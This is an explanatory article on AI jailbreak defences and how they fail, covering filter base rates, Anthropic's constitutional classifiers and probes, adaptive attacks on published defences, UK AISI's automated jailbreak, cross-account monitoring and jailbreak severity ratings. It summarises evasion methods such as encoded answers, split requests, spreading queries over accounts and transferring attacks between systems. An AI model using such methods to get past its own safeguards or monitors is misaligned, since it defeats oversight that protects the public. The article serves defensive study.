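Attacks are much rarer in real traffic than in most of these tests. Suppose a service receives a million messages, including 100 attacks, and its filter detects 95% of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless messages. That false positive rate is much lower than any that Xin and colleagues measured.

| | Messages | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 95 |
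| Harmless messages | 999,900 | about 5,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | about 5,095 |

Only 95 of the 5,095 flagged messages (1.9%) are real attacks. Catching all 100 attacks would raise the share only to 2.0%. For half of the flagged messages to be real attacks, the filter could wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 harmless messages.

A second check on the flagged messages helps more. If it also detects 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless messages it receives, about 90 attacks and 250 harmless messages remain flagged, so 26% of the flagged messages are attacks. This assumes that the two checks make independent errors. A harmless question about the history of bombs may mislead both, which would lower the share.

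These proportions limit what a company can do with a flag. Blocking 5,000 harmless messages out of a million may be tolerable, since most of those users can rephrase the question. Suspending an account after one flag would punish the senders of about 50 harmless messages for every attack.

Repeated flags are stronger evidence of an attack than a single flag. An automated attack that makes 400 attempts, the maximum for one request in the PAP experiments, would set off this filter about 380 times, whereas an honest user who sends 400 messages would set it off about twice. The gap is smaller if the filter detects the attack poorly. At the 18% detection rate from the test by Zhao and colleagues, 400 attempts would produce about 72 flags. Some honest users, such as a nurse who asks about overdoses every day or a historian of terrorism, would also be flagged far more than twice, because they write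 about the subjects on which filters make most of their mistakes.

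## Constitutional classifiers and adaptive attacks on filters, 2025 to early 2026

Open guard models such as Llama Guard cover many kinds of harm, and attackers can download and study them. In January 2025, Anthropic described a private system with the narrower aim of keeping its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain that they designed it mainly to defend against universal jailbreaks, which could let people without scientific training carry out complex processes.

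The system has an input filter and an output filter, which Anthropic calls classifiers. Both are language models that Anthropic retrained for the purpose.

### From written rules to trained filters

The work starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content. The chemistry version allows explanations of household chemicals and forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted ones. The allowed categories keep the filters from treating everything about chemistry as dangerous. For the service that forbids chocolate cake recipes, the list might forbid those recipes and any advice on baking the cake in bulk, but allow scone recipes, oven repairs and the history of cocoa.

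A language model without safety training then writes requests in every category, with harmful and harmless answers to them. The researchers create more examples by translating these, rewording them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also give a model descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and have it write new attacks. To reduce false positives, they add harmless messages from contractors to the training data. When a new threat appears, the researchers can edit the list and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

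The input filter also learns to block prompts that set up a code with the model, because the output filter might miss harmful content in a coded answer.

Chat services display an answer while the model is still writing it, so the output filter has to assess the answer before it is complete. After every token, the filter estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the service stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and the model has begun a forbidden chocolate recipe. The estimate might be 0.1 after "Preheat the oven", 0.6 after a line about melting dark chocolate, and 0.95 after the quantities of cocoa and flour. The service would then stop the answer, but the user would keep the text already displayed.

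Each answer in the training data has a single label y, which is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The filter has to predict this label from every possible beginning of the text, so the loss adds up its errors:

loss = λ · (next-token loss) + Σ error(y, pₜ)

Here pₜ is the estimate after t tokens, and the sum runs over the whole answer. The first term is the ordinary loss for predicting text, weighted by λ, which helps prevent overfitting. During training, the researchers gradually replace each estimate with the highest one so far in the answer. This matches how the service uses the filter, since a single estimate above the threshold ends the answer.

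### More than 3,000 hours of red teaming

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 183 actively took part. They could earn up to $15,000 for finding a jailbreak that made the model answer ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it scored at least half as much for detail as the answers of a model without safeguards. Sharma and colleagues estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The usual figure of "over 3,000 hours" is the bottom of that range.

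None of the 113 reports submitted answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report answered more than five, and the best participant reached six by combining several reports. One report at first seemed to have succeeded completely, because a programming error had let through up to 128 more tokens after the output filter flagged the answer.

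Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, was disappointed that Anthropic had made a universal jailbreak the goal, because he thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues give an illustrative calculation that supports their choice of goal for long processes. If a dangerous process has N steps and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer on each, like the best participant, the chance of getting detailed answers on every step is 0.6ᴺ, or 0.6% for ten steps. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard. Willison's objection still holds wherever one or two answers are enough to do harm.

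A bigger problem with the prototype was that it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, so no company could have used it.

### The later version and the public demonstration

Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version with a longer list of allowed content, new thresholds and a smaller underlying model. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak prompts. According to Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 86% of the prompts succeeded against Claude without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them.

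In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The increase was not statistically significant, although it was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. Running the classifiers took 23.7% more computing power.

These figures are for the practical version, which had so far faced only automated prompts. The prototype had withstood human red teaming but refused far too many requests. In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a week, using eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it in total.

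Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two days, and Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline universal.

Anthropic points out two ways in which the demonstration was easier than a real attack. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week. In a real service, it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered the filters and updated them against whatever those users had found.

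### Judging the answer in context

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described two weaknesses in the first design. Attackers could scatter pieces of a request through a longer text so that the input filter didn't detect it. They could also have the model disguise its answer. If a prompt tells the model to call cocoa soil and the oven a greenhouse, the recipe reads like gardening advice, and an output filter that checks only the answer has no basis for blocking it.

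Such disguises also make the model less capable. On a test of advanced science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74%, but its score fell to 49% under one of these attacks and 32% under another. The difference between the two worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that weaken the model less.

The researchers replaced the two filters with a single "exchange classifier", which checks the prompt first and then, as the model writes its answer, reads the two together. The classifier can therefore use the agreement about soil and greenhouses to interpret the gardening advice. However, it needed about 50% more computing than the two old filters.

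### A cheap first check and a probe

To reduce compute, Cunningham and colleagues first screened traffic with a lighter classifier, in the same kind of two-stage arrangement as the cyber guard on Claude Opus 5. This first classifier can have many false positives because a flag leads to a second check, not a refusal. In this version, about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage.

The final version replaces the first classifier with a linear probe, which multiplies each of the activations that Claude computes anyway by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

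P(harmful) = σ(w · activations + b)

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

Training a probe to score unfinished text is difficult because harmful and harmless answers can begin with the same words. A permitted scone recipe and a forbidden chocolate cake recipe, for example, may both open with "Preheat the oven". If half the answers with that opening are harmful, an ordinary loss pushes the probe's score towards 50% at the first words, even though they are harmless. The researchers therefore gave little weight to tokens where the probe scores the text as harmless, so that it can rate the opening as safe and raise its score when the cocoa appears. They also averaged the probe's scores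 over 16 tokens during training, so that a single odd word doesn't trigger it.

When the probe flags an exchange, the second classifier reads it, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

Positive scores point towards harm and negative ones away from it. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is −0.25, so the classifier can outweigh a false alarm from the probe. Combining the two works well because their mistakes overlap less than those of two separate classifiers. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's formula for layered filters, this smaller overlap corresponds to a lower ρ.

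Anthropic also argues that a model's internal activity is much harder for attackers to manipulate than its final answer. Persuasive prompts may be an exception, since Zhao and colleagues found that some lowered the harmfulness signal in a model's activations.

### What the second round of red teaming found

Red teamers attacked all four designs. Cunningham and colleagues counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever an attack got the guarded model to answer more than five of eight target questions with answers that scored at least half as high as an unguarded model's. The table shows how much compute each design uses relative to the first.

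| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output filters | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 28% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The final system adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. In an estimated 1,736 hours of red teaming, no one found a jailbreak that drew answers to all eight questions with half the detail an unguarded model would give.

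The final system clearly uses less compute, but the evidence that it is more secure rests on very few discovered vulnerabilities. If it were as vulnerable as the first design, we would expect 198,000 queries to reveal 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and to reveal one or none about 12% of the time, assuming independent discoveries. The questions, rewards and guarded models also changed between rounds.

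No participant in the third system's red teaming found a jailbreak that made the model answer every question as fully as an unguarded model would. But expert attackers outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools, which is a reason for caution about the red-teaming result.

Anthropic measured the 0.05% refusal rate in December 2025 by running the final system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent 5.5% of this traffic to the second stage. Anthropic presents the result as an 87% fall from the original 0.38%, but by the time of these tests the first design refused only 0.073%, so most of the fall predates the exchange classifier and the probe. Some of the flagged queries may have been real attacks, in which case the false positive rate is below 0.05%.

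### Why old attacks flatter a defence

Sharma and colleagues measured the fall from 86% to 4.4% on a fixed set of attacks, which they made harder by including techniques they had left out of the training data. Many other developers just reuse published prompts, which earlier researchers found by searching for weaknesses in other systems.

Attackers adapt to a new filter by discarding prompts that fail and building on those that come close, which a test on a fixed collection of prompts does not capture. If a filter stops 99 of 100 old prompts, its developers can report an attack success rate of 1%, but an attacker who finds the prompt that works can keep using it. The 1% rate does not measure how hard that prompt is to find.

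In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations tested 12 published defences with attacks tuned to each one (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*). The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

The table covers 11 of the defences. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injections.

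| Defence | Type | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | changes to the prompt | above 95% |
| RPO | optimised system prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers, StruQ | retrained model | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | retrained model | 96% |
| Protect AI, Prompt Guard, Model Armor | content filter | above 90% |
| PIGuard | content filter | 71% |
| MELON | hidden test | 95% |

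Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. Attacks on MELON succeeded 95% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of how the defence works, and 76% without it. The twelfth defence, Data Sentinel, also failed, but its test measured how accurately the model carried out the attacker's task instead of its own.

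Nasr and colleagues used three kinds of automated search and held an online competition with more than 500 participants. In the scenarios where they compared the two, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human attackers 100%. A defence counted as broken by the human attackers if any one of them broke it, and many people trying different ideas have an advantage over one search program. Even so, the result suggests that the failure of automated attacks is not enough reason to trust a defence.

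The four content filters in this study are a much weaker test of Anthropic's approach than the headline suggests. Three of them are small classifiers, and Nasr and colleagues attacked all four with prompt injections. These are harder to recognise than requests for help making weapons, because the same instruction to delete a file may be proper in one email and hostile in another. A useful answer about making a weapon has to contain details that an output filter can catch. The automated search also had access to the filters' confidence scores, which a closed service would not normally reveal.

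The researchers deliberately set no tight limit on computing because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. Their success rates therefore don't show how much computing an attack needs. They still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks, but adding more filters did not solve the problem in their tests.

### Automated success against deployed classifiers

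Until early 2026, the known universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's classifiers had been found by people, sometimes with automated help. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, then developed a fully automated method. Its paper *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026) reports that the method, with only black-box access, produced universal jailbreaks against both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the input filter of OpenAI's GPT-5.

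The institute used questions about biological misuse that had not been used in the search, and scored each answer by how many specific technical details it contained. The scores are therefore not shares of questions answered.

| System attacked | Average score | Best of 50 tries | Cost of search | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers | 25.5% | 39.9% | $330 | 660,000 |
| The same, with basic prompting added | 68% | 80.4% | – | – |
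| GPT-5 input filter | 75.6% | 94.3% | $210 | 800,000 |

Without the attack, the score against Anthropic's classifiers was zero. Anthropic confirmed that the jailbreak would have met its reward programme's standard for a universal jailbreak, and that it knew of no earlier fully automated black-box attack to succeed against these classifiers. The institute does not identify the version it attacked, so the result may not apply to the January 2026 system.

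The figure of a few hundred dollars also understates the cost of the whole attack because it leaves out months of research. A researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the method, even with the institute's help. The institute used a separate jailbreak, found by a person, to overcome the model's own refusals, though it considers such jailbreaks much easier to develop. It withheld the attack's text, its code and some details of the method. It informed both companies before publication, and both have since built countermeasures.

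The most important condition was that UK AISI worked on accounts the companies had agreed not to ban. It says repeated flags would probably have led to an ordinary account being banned.

### Monitoring across messages

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) notes that the search sets off many flags, which a company may be able to detect by looking at many messages together. UK AISI recommends this kind of monitoring because better filters alone may not stop the attack.

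The number of queries the search needs gives the defender an advantage. If the filter flagged even half of the 660,000 queries, the search would produce 330,000 flags. An attacker could spread the queries over many accounts, but if the company suspended each account after ten flags, the search would use up 33,000 accounts.

A company can also look for attacks by connecting activity across accounts. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for cyberattacks that are split among accounts so that each part looks harmless. In one real case, attackers used Anthropic's coding tool in this way against about thirty targets, and Anthropic uncovered the operation by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

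The monitor first gives each request a suspicion score, as an ordinary filter would, and then groups it with similar requests from all users. When the scores of the most suspicious requests in a group add up to a set threshold, a language model reads those requests together and judges whether they belong to one attack. With a threshold of 2, for instance, five requests that score 0.45 each would trigger this review, although none would be flagged alone.

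In simulated traffic, the monitor detected divided attacks about 30% earlier than a standard monitor and caused almost no delay for about 99% of requests. The simulation contained only 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, far fewer than a real service would have, and the advantage shrank as the harmless traffic grew. During two months of red teaming, Brown and colleagues found that the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variations of the same prompt on different accounts, as an automated search does by design.

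Monitoring works less well when individual messages look harmless. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a monitor that adds up the harmfulness of a conversation turn by turn. The monitor flagged 306 (12%) of the 2,526 conversations that ended in a successful jailbreak, a lower rate than the 15% it flagged among the other conversations. Attackers had split their requests into polite questions that each scored close to zero, so the totals also stayed close to zero. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) likewise found that requests split into parts could often get past a monitor that follows a user across separate conversations.

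An attacker searching for a universal jailbreak sets off many flags, but using the finished jailbreak may set off none. The company therefore has its best chance of stopping the attack during the search, while it can still ban the accounts and retrain the filter on the prompts that are getting close to working.

### Hiding the layers from the attacker

Attackers can avoid most of this monitoring if they search for a working attack elsewhere. *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI, tested this possibility on a layered system built from open models. The researchers first ran three existing attacks, of which PAP was the strongest. PAP got some requests past every purpose-built guard model. But when the filter was a general language model given a few written examples, PAP's success rate on a set of unambiguously harmful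 requests was zero.

An attack they designed to defeat the layers one after another succeeded on 71% of the same requests, but it depended on knowing which layer had blocked each attempt. When they developed the attack on a different system and transferred it without that knowledge, it still succeeded on 33%. The transferred attack needed only 40 queries per request on the target, which would be much harder to notice than hundreds of thousands.

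The models were small, and the filters lacked the extensive training data used for Anthropic's. But the researchers set the thresholds so that each system refused 15% of harmless prompts, which favoured the defence.

The peer-reviewed version of *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) advises companies that build such systems to test the whole system against attacks designed for all its layers, since the zero result for PAP was little guide to what a better-informed attacker could do. They should also keep their filter models private, along with close relatives of those models and any service that lets outsiders query a filter separately. A company that starts from a public model can at least retrain it on private data, so that a prompt developed on the public version is less likely to transfer.

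McKenzie and colleagues also recommend making all refusals look the same, whether from a filter or the model. The chat model itself could write the refusal when a filter blocks a prompt. Response times have to match too, because an unusually quick refusal suggests that the input filter stopped the prompt before the model ran. They suggest running every prompt through all the stages even after one has flagged it. This uses computing time that an input filter would otherwise save, and gives honest users less information about why they were refused.

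## Released models in 2026: the cost of a jailbreak, the Fable 5 suspension and severity ratings

By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had jailbroken every model it had tested. Since a skilled team can apparently break all of them, knowing that a jailbreak exists doesn't help compare companies. Testers have therefore begun to measure how much time or money it takes to find one, and how much it helps the attacker.

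### From ten minutes to seven hours

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about UK AISI's work, Davies (2025) compared models by how long his team took to find a universal jailbreak. The team broke one model in about ten minutes with a public attack it already knew. Another model, released six months later, took more than seven hours.

Davies calls this a rough measure, and he chose the two models to illustrate progress. The team also built more sophisticated attacks whenever companies strengthened their safeguards, so the rise from ten minutes to seven hours may understate how much the safeguards improved.

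The time also depended on the subject. For one model, the team needed about five hours to get answers about biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Across the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from 30 minutes to five hours. A developer can therefore truthfully report strong safeguards for a new model while users post offensive answers from it online.

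General capability was a weak predictor of how well models resisted jailbreaks in a competition that UK AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan. Scores on a test of advanced science questions explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Some people had expected more capable models to be harder to jailbreak because they would recognise the attack. Davies credits most of the improvement to targeted work, such as separate classifiers and extra training. The gap between biology and other subjects is better evidence for this than the competition, because it appeared within a single model, where general capability can't explain it.

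UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published later that month, also found that every tested system was vulnerable and that protection varied widely, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*.

### The price of a universal jailbreak

In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI, which developed the STACK attack on layered filters, expressed the effort of jailbreaking a model in dollars. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested models from four companies on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives and cyberattacks.

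The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. Some can carry a harmful request by themselves. Others add a persona or a false claim of authority, disguise the text, or send a fixed follow-up message. The techniques have more than 100 million valid combinations, so a program picked 1,000 of them at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together 500 more.

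The researchers tried each combination on eight requests per domain. If it succeeded on at least half, they tried it on 24 more, and if it succeeded on at least half of those, they tried it on the full set of 72. They called a combination a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set in any domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert combinations | Average cost by random search |
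|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |

The red-teamer's experience made a large difference. 77% of the expert combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok and 46% were for Gemini, compared with 6.3% and 1.8% of the random ones. Someone with that experience would probably break Grok within a few tries, so the $58 is closer to the price for a beginner who has FAR.AI's tools.

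The $58 is also an average, the total cost of the random search divided by the 63 jailbreaks it found. A real attacker needs only one jailbreak but has to confirm that it works reliably. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, for an attacker who tests random combinations one at a time on eight requests, drops those that do badly and tests the rest on about 100. In the four domains where random search found universal jailbreaks, this attacker would spend $102 to $206 on Grok and $307 to $581 on Gemini.

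For cyberattacks with Grok, FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a price of $24. The second estimate, which adjusts for near-identical jailbreaks and gives less weight to those that barely pass, was $206. The choice of method can change the price more than eightfold, but it did not change the ranking of the models.

The researchers could calculate only a minimum cost for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. If 3 in every 1,000 random combinations worked, a search of 1,000 would miss them all only about 5% of the time, so the true share is probably lower. The researchers used this kind of reasoning to calculate the minimum of $14,200. It is the same for both models, so it doesn't show which is safer, and it applies only to attackers who search this way.

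### What the leaderboard leaves out

Timm and colleagues excluded any attack that adjusts its prompts in response to the target. That rules out most automated attacks since 2023, including GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP, but would still allow a persuasive rewrite made in a single step. The researchers acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be especially effective against the best-protected models but considered them too expensive to run at this scale.

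The results for biology are harder to interpret. Random search found no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four models, including Grok and Gemini. But when checked against human verdicts, the automated judges missed a third of the successful biology answers. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score only about 67% and fall below the 75% threshold. The threshold could still be reached, since the expert combinations included ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. The judges may miss fewer of the clearest answers, but random search's failure to find any biology jailbreaks is still weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

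All 360 test requests were harmful, so the leaderboard gives no false positive rate, and a model that refused every message would tie for first place. The researchers also didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate. They doubt this affects the ranking, because the models differed so much in the number of jailbreaks found.

FAR.AI concludes more broadly that an attacker who is refused can switch to a weaker model. One company's filters then protect the public only from harms that its model could enable and the poorly guarded ones couldn't. FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard requiring companies' models to withstand common, publicly known techniques. It stresses that a model that meets the standard isn't necessarily secure.

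Timm and colleagues, like Davies, attribute the best results to investment, in this case more than a year of work on layered safeguards such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. The two Grok models are further evidence that newer models are not automatically safer. Random search found more universal jailbreaks overall for Grok 4.5 than for its predecessor, although Grok 4.5 had none of the earlier model's biology jailbreaks.

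### Two results for GPT-5.6 Sol

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing up to the model's launch and developed some of them within hours, according to Penligent, a security vendor that summarised OpenAI's system card of 9 July 2026.

OpenAI reports that it also used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time, about 80 years on a single processor, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, but people at UK AISI still found more.

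The two results are compatible because UK AISI tested the system before its launch, whereas FAR.AI tested the public version in the week of 13 July. OpenAI may have blocked the reported jailbreaks in between. UK AISI also had extensive "grey-box" access, which gave it more information than an ordinary customer has but less than someone with access to the model's full internals. FAR.AI's own STACK experiments had shown that such information can matter a great deal.

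The method probably matters most. FAR.AI's program tried fixed combinations and moved on when they failed, whereas UK AISI's experts could study a failure and change the attack.

The earlier GPT-5.5 followed the same pattern. UK AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept UK AISI from checking the final version. FAR.AI later found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 either. OpenAI's updates or FAR.AI's different method may explain this.

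Expert time can also be cheaper than random search. If a specialist charged $200 an hour, six hours would cost $1,200, less than a tenth of FAR.AI's minimum for the best-protected models. But the specialist would need years of experience and, in UK AISI's case, the company's cooperation. Neither test measured how far an ordinary criminal would get without that experience or cooperation.

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, an AI Frontiers article co-written by a FAR.AI researcher, discusses both results and calls for better ways to report jailbreaks. It also cites the suspension of Claude Fable 5, an example of what can happen when a company and a government have no agreed way to judge such a report.

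### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong filters against cyber misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work.

Researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable 5's filters. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the bypass got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one.

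The US government learned of the report, and on 12 June it imposed export controls on both models. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using them inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone that evening.

In a statement that day, which Willison quoted on his website, Anthropic said the government's letter had not explained the security concern in detail. The company had received only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, and it said other public models could find the same vulnerabilities without any bypass.

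By 15 June, Anthropic's researchers were reportedly meeting officials in Washington. The news site Axios said one possible solution was for Anthropic to make sure nobody could jailbreak its models, but added that this might be impossible.

Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, objected to treating the behaviour as a jailbreak. Anthropic had shown her the government's copy of the report, and she said Anthropic was not paying her. In her view, the model had done ordinary defensive work, and nobody could remove that ability without making it worse at such work. Anthropic thinks it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It says it aims to make them expensive to produce and to find the serious ones before attackers do.

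Anthropic later tested whether other models could do what the bypass had allowed. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models tested, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Moussouris had also judged the behaviour harmless. Techzine agreed that the jailbreak was minor at most, though it admitted that it knew few of the details.

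On 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations. It lifted the export controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also says that researchers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

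The 99% figure applies to one known technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would stop an attacker who changed the technique. Anthropic also acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say by how much. When the classifier blocks a request, the service tells the user and passes the request to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

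### When a jailbreak gives the attacker nothing

The dispute was partly about what counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this buffer a "safety margin", and Fable 5 had a much larger one than earlier models.

A service that forbids chocolate cake recipes might, for example, block every recipe that uses cocoa. A prompt that gets it to explain how to make hot chocolate has bypassed the filter, and a researcher who counted only filter failures would record a success, even though the user still has no cake recipe. Anthropic classed the Amazon finding as a minor jailbreak of this kind, distinct from universal jailbreaks and from narrow harmful ones, which unlock a single dangerous behaviour.

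In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). The rating depends on four factors: how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily an attacker can obtain it. A jailbreak that scores zero on the first factor is rated 0 whatever its other scores.

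The baseline is whatever tools exist at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been rated severe. The same jailbreak would rate zero today, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

### The Frontier Model Forum's draft rating

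In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released a similar framework, as Kumari reported in *Explained*. It also covers only cyberattacks. It gives a jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3, and the table shows what 0 and 3 mean for each, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*.

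| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond existing models and tools | About what the model could do without safeguards |
| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer the model | A novice can run a largely automated attack |
| Ease of discovery | Requires great expense, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

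The first two scores measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. The framework combines them into a final rating from low to critical.

In an invented case, a researcher finds a prompt in January that gets a guarded model to discover flaws that public tools miss in one type of business software. The model does this well, but less well than it would without safeguards, so the capability gain might be 2. The prompt works on several similar programs but for no other kind of attack, so its scope might be 1. An experienced user has to correct the model along the way, which suggests a 1 for deployment. The researcher needed months of work and privileged access to find the prompt, so discovery scores 0.

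In March, someone posts the prompt on a public forum. In June, another company releases a model that finds the same flaws without a jailbreak.

| Component | January | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Capability scope | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of deployment | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of discovery | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Simple total | 4 | 7 | 5 |

If the scores were added together, the jailbreak would rank higher in June than in January, even though by June it gives an attacker nothing new. The Forum avoids this by treating capability gain as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. A jailbreak with no capability gain therefore can't earn a high rating just because it is easy to find and use. The Forum adds that companies should handle a jailbreak that scores zero through their usual security procedures, and that a zero doesn't mean the jailbreak is harmless.

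If Anthropic's comparison with other models is right, the Fable 5 bypass would score 0 for capability gain. UK AISI's jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol would probably score high for scope because they were universal, but low for ease of discovery because the institute had privileged access. FAR.AI's jailbreaks for Grok and Gemini would be much easier to discover, since most of the techniques came from public sources.

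With a moving baseline, a rating can accurately reflect the risk added by one jailbreak but hide the combined risk from several models, a problem that FAR.AI's leaderboard makes visible. Suppose two companies offer equally capable models, and attackers can easily jailbreak one of them. A new jailbreak for the better-guarded model would get a low rating because it adds little to what attackers can already do. Each company could then point to the other's weak filters as a reason not to hurry.

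Companies may also disagree about the baseline, because the result depends on which other models they test and how hard they try to get the same answer. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic made the comparison itself. Techzine doubted that a common scale would spread widely, especially to Chinese developers. It also noted that OpenAI was not among the partners Anthropic named when announcing its plan for such a scale on 30 June. OpenAI is a founding member of the Forum, so the later draft at least has a broader base. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework before then.

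### Independent measurements in December 2026

Ratings like these require test results from outside the company whose model is under review. On 1 December, Gray Swan (2026) launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public collection of 17 benchmarks, 12 of which it developed with NVIDIA. Gray Swan also runs private evaluations for AI companies, but it says it pays for the public ones itself and keeps full editorial control.

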